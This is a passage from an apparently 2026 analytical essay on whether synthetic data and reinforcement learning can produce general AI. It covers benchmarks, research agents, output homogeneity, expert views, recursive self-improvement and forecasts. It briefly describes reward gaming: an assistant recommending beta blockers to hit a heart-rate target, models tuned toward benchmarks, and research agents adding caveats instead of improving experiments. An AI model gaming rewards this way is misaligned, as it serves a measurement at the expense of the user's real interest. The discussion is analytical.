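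The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models, because the standard harness is the same for all of them. The 99.9% shows what the model can do with software suited to it, and any system people use would also include such software. On either figure, scores rose very quickly on a test designed to resist memorisation, which is evidence against the view that models can handle only what they have seen before.

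The result is weaker evidence about tasks without an easy check, because each environment has a goal and the test can measure whether a player has reached it. A developer could therefore build similar games and train a model on them with reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know how much OpenAI did this, or how much of Astra's training data came from models. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

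### Open research questions

Research without a fixed score is closer to the work Reed has in mind. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personalities that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and access to graphics chips and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

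The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human engineering help. Nine of the researchers' 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up as soon as a test failed. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

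The agents could also use AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their claims rather than designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the model may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case developers could train it using the reviewer's verdicts as rewards. But both papers were bad, so the experiment shows only that the reviewer rejected bad work. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, and a model would learn nothing from training against it.

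Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also had their own views on how to answer the questions, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software on one of the questions, failed in much the same ways. The experiment did not include Astra or other models released later. It is still the most direct evidence here on whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to general ability. These agents had to decide for themselves whether a failed experiment refuted an idea or had tested it badly, whereas an agent looking for a proof, as in the mathematical results, can check whether it has found one.

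### Sameness in open-ended answers

Many requests have thousands of good answers, and a system capable of open-ended novelty should be able to find a wide range of them. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 such requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth produced the same nine words.

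How much sameness this shows depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as a reference. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. Some sameness therefore remains, but much less than the first comparison suggests. Jiang and colleagues now describe the 0.1 figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

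The metaphors for time show the concentration more directly. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the answers from 43 of the original models and in 81% of those from 15 newer ones. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody has measured how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers online from people but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

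Asking for something less obvious helped somewhat. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers were too unclear to classify. The models can therefore produce some unusual answers, but it is easier to get them to vary their wording than their ideas.

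Factual answers show a different trend over time. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and elsewhere, asked 27 models about 155 topics and split 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. If pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i, their measure of diversity is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the diversity is about 2.6.

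By this measure, the output of most model families became more diverse between late 2022 and 2025, though Qwen was an exception. But even GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621, while the top pages of a web search scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The true gap is probably larger because of how the researchers sampled the search results. Models gave more diverse output when they could consult web pages. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, which the researchers think may be because they memorise more. The measure does not depend on whether claims are true, so a model can raise its score by making varied mistakes.

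*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports a similar narrowness. In tests in two fields, leading models often reduced a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. This matters for a system meant to produce new knowledge, which may come from an unusual explanation or line of reasoning.

None of these studies shows that training on model outputs caused the sameness. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data and shared sources of human text as possible reasons why different models resemble each other, but they tested neither. Factual diversity rose in years when developers were using more synthetic data, which does not fit well with the idea that such data simply reduces diversity, although the models also changed in many other ways. Separating the causes would require training otherwise identical models on different shares of model-written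 text and giving them the same open-ended requests.

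## What experts and forecasters expect

The experiments cover tasks with checkable results much better than other tasks, so predictions about general intelligence depend heavily on judgement. Several prominent researchers think today's language models will fall short, and most of them have founded companies to build something else. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded AMI Labs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has left DeepMind to start his own company. Their predictions also promote their companies, just as OpenAI's and Anthropic's predictions promote theirs.

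### Synthetic data or experience

In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the use of synthetic data to improve language models "a big mistake". He and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. A program that generates data describes a small world its programmers invented, which leaves out, for example, how a robot's motors wear down or what another person is thinking. Any learner will therefore encounter things its training did not cover, and it has to be able to learn from them when it does.

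Javed adds that someone has to decide which synthetic data are good, and for now people do. He imagines a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. A developer would need experts who knew what synthetic data to generate for it, unless the drone learned from its own flights. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some recent self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers must have corrected those simulations repeatedly after seeing how the cars did on real roads. He wants agents to learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

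Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that data from AI agents' own interactions will "dwarf the scale of human data". Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The later proofs are AI-generated data in the usual sense, since a program wrote them, but Silver and Sutton call them experience because the system acted and something outside it responded.

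Silver and Sutton want data that keep improving as the agent does, so they reject fixed procedures for generating them. For example, once a model can solve every multiplication problem with up to three digits, it learns nothing more from a program that only generates such problems. The self-play experiments suggest that continually improving data are hard to produce, because models that set their own problems ran short of useful new ones even when a Python interpreter corrected them.

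Part of the disagreement over synthetic data is therefore about words. Sutton can call synthetic data a mistake and still welcome a hundred million machine-written proofs. But he and Javed also disagree with language-model developers about whether people can keep supplying enough environments and checks by hand. Javed asks who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday. The experiments partly support him, since people chose the types of task for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, and AlphaEvolve did much better when experts used it. It would be evidence against his view if a language model designed successful training data for the echolocating drone without expert help.

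Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, while someone who eats the cake can report whether it was good. An agent trained on experts' guesses cannot discover a recipe that the experts wrongly dismiss. An AI trained on human answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms and would have needed experiments to get beyond them.

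Such measurements can mislead too. An assistant rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, which lower heart rate without making the user fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest combining several measurements and letting the user's feedback adjust the combination. This might prevent the beta blocker recommendation, but it brings back human judgement, and they report no test of the idea.

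### Human text as a starting point

Sutton also doubts that human text is a good place to start. He told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He thinks prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so it makes sense only if the learner can later find out what is true. A language model in conversation doesn't find out whether it gave the right reply, and its weights stay the same when something unexpected happens. Sutton accepts that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience. In practice, he says, researchers become attached to the human knowledge and lose to others whose methods make better use of computation, a pattern he calls the bitter lesson.

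Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replies that imitation prepares a model to learn from experience. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but were needed to get from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. He also points out that AlphaGo became superhuman despite starting from human games, although AlphaZero, which used none, was stronger.

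In the experiments on language models, reinforcement learning needed a pretrained model to get started, which supports Patel on this point. Sutton's complaint that there is no right answer applies to pretraining, but not to training with a checker. He told Patel that mathematics is different because working out what follows from known rules is a kind of planning, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. They therefore disagree mainly about how far a model that starts from human text can go outside mathematics and programming.

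Patel concedes that the environments in which language models practise are "human furnished playgrounds" and that a general intelligence would have to learn continually from its surroundings. If language models reach general intelligence first, he expects the systems they build next to follow Sutton's approach.

One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new example damages what it learned before. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and regularly adding new units with random settings so the network can keep learning. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch this way, because the method also learns how to learn. Patel suggests letting a language model decide when to fine-tune itself and on what. Neither proposal has yet produced a general system that learns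 on the job as a person does.

### Driving lessons

LeCun told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). A month later in Seoul, he granted that they do very well at programming and mathematics, as IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports. He says this is because sequences in those fields are predictable, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. This year's mathematical results therefore don't contradict his view. His evidence is that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. He wants to build world models, systems that learn physical regularities and predict the effects of actions.

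LeCun also compares how much data a large language model and a child take in, according to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. The model may train on 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at about three bytes each. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, and if the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, that makes about 115 terabytes. By this measure, a four-year-old has taken in more data through sight than the model has from text.

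LeCun's comparison is a weak argument that intelligence requires vision. Much of what the eyes send changes little from one moment to the next, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. People born blind become as intelligent as anyone else. His argument is stronger for tasks that depend on physical skill, because much of what a driver or a plumber knows has never been written down.

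Sutskever draws a different lesson from the teenage driver. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that evolution may have given people much of what driving requires, and that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for either. He concludes that people have a better method of learning, and that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

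To explain this, Sutskever imagines two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate more, and train on all of them. He suspects developers also choose training environments with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models do better on tests than at work.

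LeCun and Sutskever therefore disagree about what is missing. If LeCun is right, more model-written text will not help much, but data from the physical world might. If Sutskever is right, the main problem is how models learn, and a better method could get more out of any kind of data.

Sutskever once found self-play attractive because it turns computing power into training without any data. He now thinks games between competing agents are "too narrow", since they mostly teach skills such as negotiation and strategy. He thinks the idea survives in setups where one model looks for mistakes in another's work. His objection does not directly apply to models that set their own programming problems, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner does, although those problems also trained only a narrow range of skills.

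He also doubted that scaling up a hundredfold would transform what models can do. Since then, language models have proved major theorems and learned unfamiliar games, so existing methods could clearly achieve more than they had. But these results are weaker evidence against his claim about generalisation, because proofs and games have clear standards of success.

### Open-endedness and superhuman intelligence

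In 2024, Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind agreed that more human text would not be enough, but they were more hopeful about language models. They argued that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because people keep inventing things that extend their abilities, and a system that surpassed people would have to do the same. This follows almost automatically if the tasks used to judge the system include research, but a system could outdo every person at a fixed list of existing jobs without ever inventing anything.

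Hughes and colleagues consider it unlikely that a developer could collect a dataset that teaches an AI system to keep making new discoveries. People seldom keep full records of how an idea developed, including the false starts. What counts as new also changes with every discovery, so the system has to keep adapting. They take as their model the scientific method, in which researchers propose a hypothesis, test it against evidence and build on the result.

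Hughes and colleagues thought that only a few steps might remain, because language models contain broad knowledge, including of what people find interesting, that earlier open-ended programs lacked. One of those programs, POET, evolved simulated terrain together with agents that learned to cross it. It would run out of novelty once its agents could cross every terrain it could build. A language model could propose new kinds of task. The researchers suggested combining such models with reinforcement learning, self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary search.

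Evolutionary search has since produced new results, as with AlphaEvolve, but there has been less success with task generation, where self-play loops have stalled. A system also stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer understand its output. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody could follow would come close to this, until someone turned it into mathematics people could understand.

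### Whether AI speeds up its own development

AI systems might overcome some of these limits if they could do the research themselves. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* by akiranin quotes a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) warn that different definitions of the term have caused a lot of confusion.

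In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude directed this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is not independent. In a system card also from September, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

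These findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude now does that part instantly while the rest takes as long as before. The job then takes 74% of the original time, so progress is 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half the working time. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because some of what it leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

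Faster AI progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. In this model, whether AI capabilities accelerate depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

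In a simplified loop with two links, AI that is 10% better might make research 5% faster, an elasticity of 0.5, and research that is 10% faster might make AI 8% better than it would otherwise have been, an elasticity of 0.8. The product of the two elasticities is 0.4, so each improvement in AI leads to another 40% as large. An initial improvement of 10% leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, then 0.64%, and the total approaches about 17%. The loop adds to progress but dies out without new help from outside.

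Now suppose a 10% improvement in AI makes research 15% faster. The product rises to 1.2, and the same initial improvement leads to further improvements of 12%, then 14.4%, then about 17.3%. In this example, acceleration sustains itself as long as the product stays above 1, which becomes more difficult if new ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad improvement. If a model gets 10% better at research benchmarks but only 2% better at actual research, the second version of the loop yields a further 2.4% instead of 12%, and the effective product falls to 0.24. Reed raises this possibility in *The Goodhart Singularity*. A company that measures progress by benchmarks can therefore believe a loop is self-sustaining when it is not.

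Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger. Cunningham works at METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, and his co-authors are mostly university economists, so their assessment is more independent than Anthropic's. It also estimates how the loops behave, while Anthropic's index measures who leads the work at one company.

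Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a more dramatic result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They include a second channel, in which a larger economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. This is compatible with the other paper, which Basil Halperin also co-wrote, because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's loops are strong enough, while the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated. Claude leads about a quarter of the work at one company, so full automation is still far off.

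Others expect the loops to weaken as they run. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding more agents brings more repetition and waste. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, who names data and computing power as bottlenecks. He sells practice environments, so he stands to gain from the shortage, but he also sees how much work they take to make. The data bottleneck will ease if better AI can write its own environments, but if engineers still have to build them by hand, faster research will not translate fully into better models.

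### Forecasts of general intelligence

Forecasts of general intelligence differ by decades, partly because they concern different achievements.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
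| Sutskever | November 2025 | An AI that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and about 1,800 to 1,900 people contributed to each of its two dates. The four-year gap shows how much the forecast depends on the definition, even within one community. The weaker definition requires no physical skill, so LeCun could accept that a language model had met it and still deny that the model had human-level intelligence.

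The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The chance of reaching it by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% rather than 50%, although medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

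The AI Futures Project, known for scenarios of very fast progress, closely follows METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. This spring, METR put the horizon of a leading model at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 or 15 months at the project's rate, but two years at the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025. A model that completes half of such month-long tasks would still fall well short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

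All these forecasts predate the proofs announced between September and November 2026. Forecasters who took those proofs as a sign of general research ability would probably choose earlier dates, while those who think success in mathematics transfers poorly to other work would have less reason to change their forecasts.

None of the definitions specifies whether people or models produced the training data. Metaculus's weaker definition comes closest because it allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but this limit is meant to prevent memorisation and applies no matter who wrote the exams. Two people can therefore give the same forecast for opposite reasons. One might give a 50% chance to general intelligence by 2035 because she expects models to learn almost everything from their own checked attempts. Another might think such training is a dead end but give the same 50% because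 he expects robots that learn from the physical world.

Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive also limit the probability that it will arrive through training on AI-generated data. Someone who gives general intelligence a 40% chance by 2050 cannot consistently give more than 40% to its arriving by that route by then. Today's leading models owe part of their ability to reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and the stock of public human text is estimated to run out around 2028. Forecasts that extend recent trends beyond that date implicitly assume that AI-generated data, or something else, will continue to make up for the shortage.

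Forecasters could address the dispute by estimating the chance that general intelligence arrives by a given date under different limits on training. One scenario could allow unlimited model-written data with automatic checks, but no new human text or physical experiments after 2026. Another could add experience from the physical world. Sutton and LeCun would presumably give the second scenario a much higher probability than the first, while someone who expects skills from mathematics and programming to transfer widely would give the two closer probabilities.
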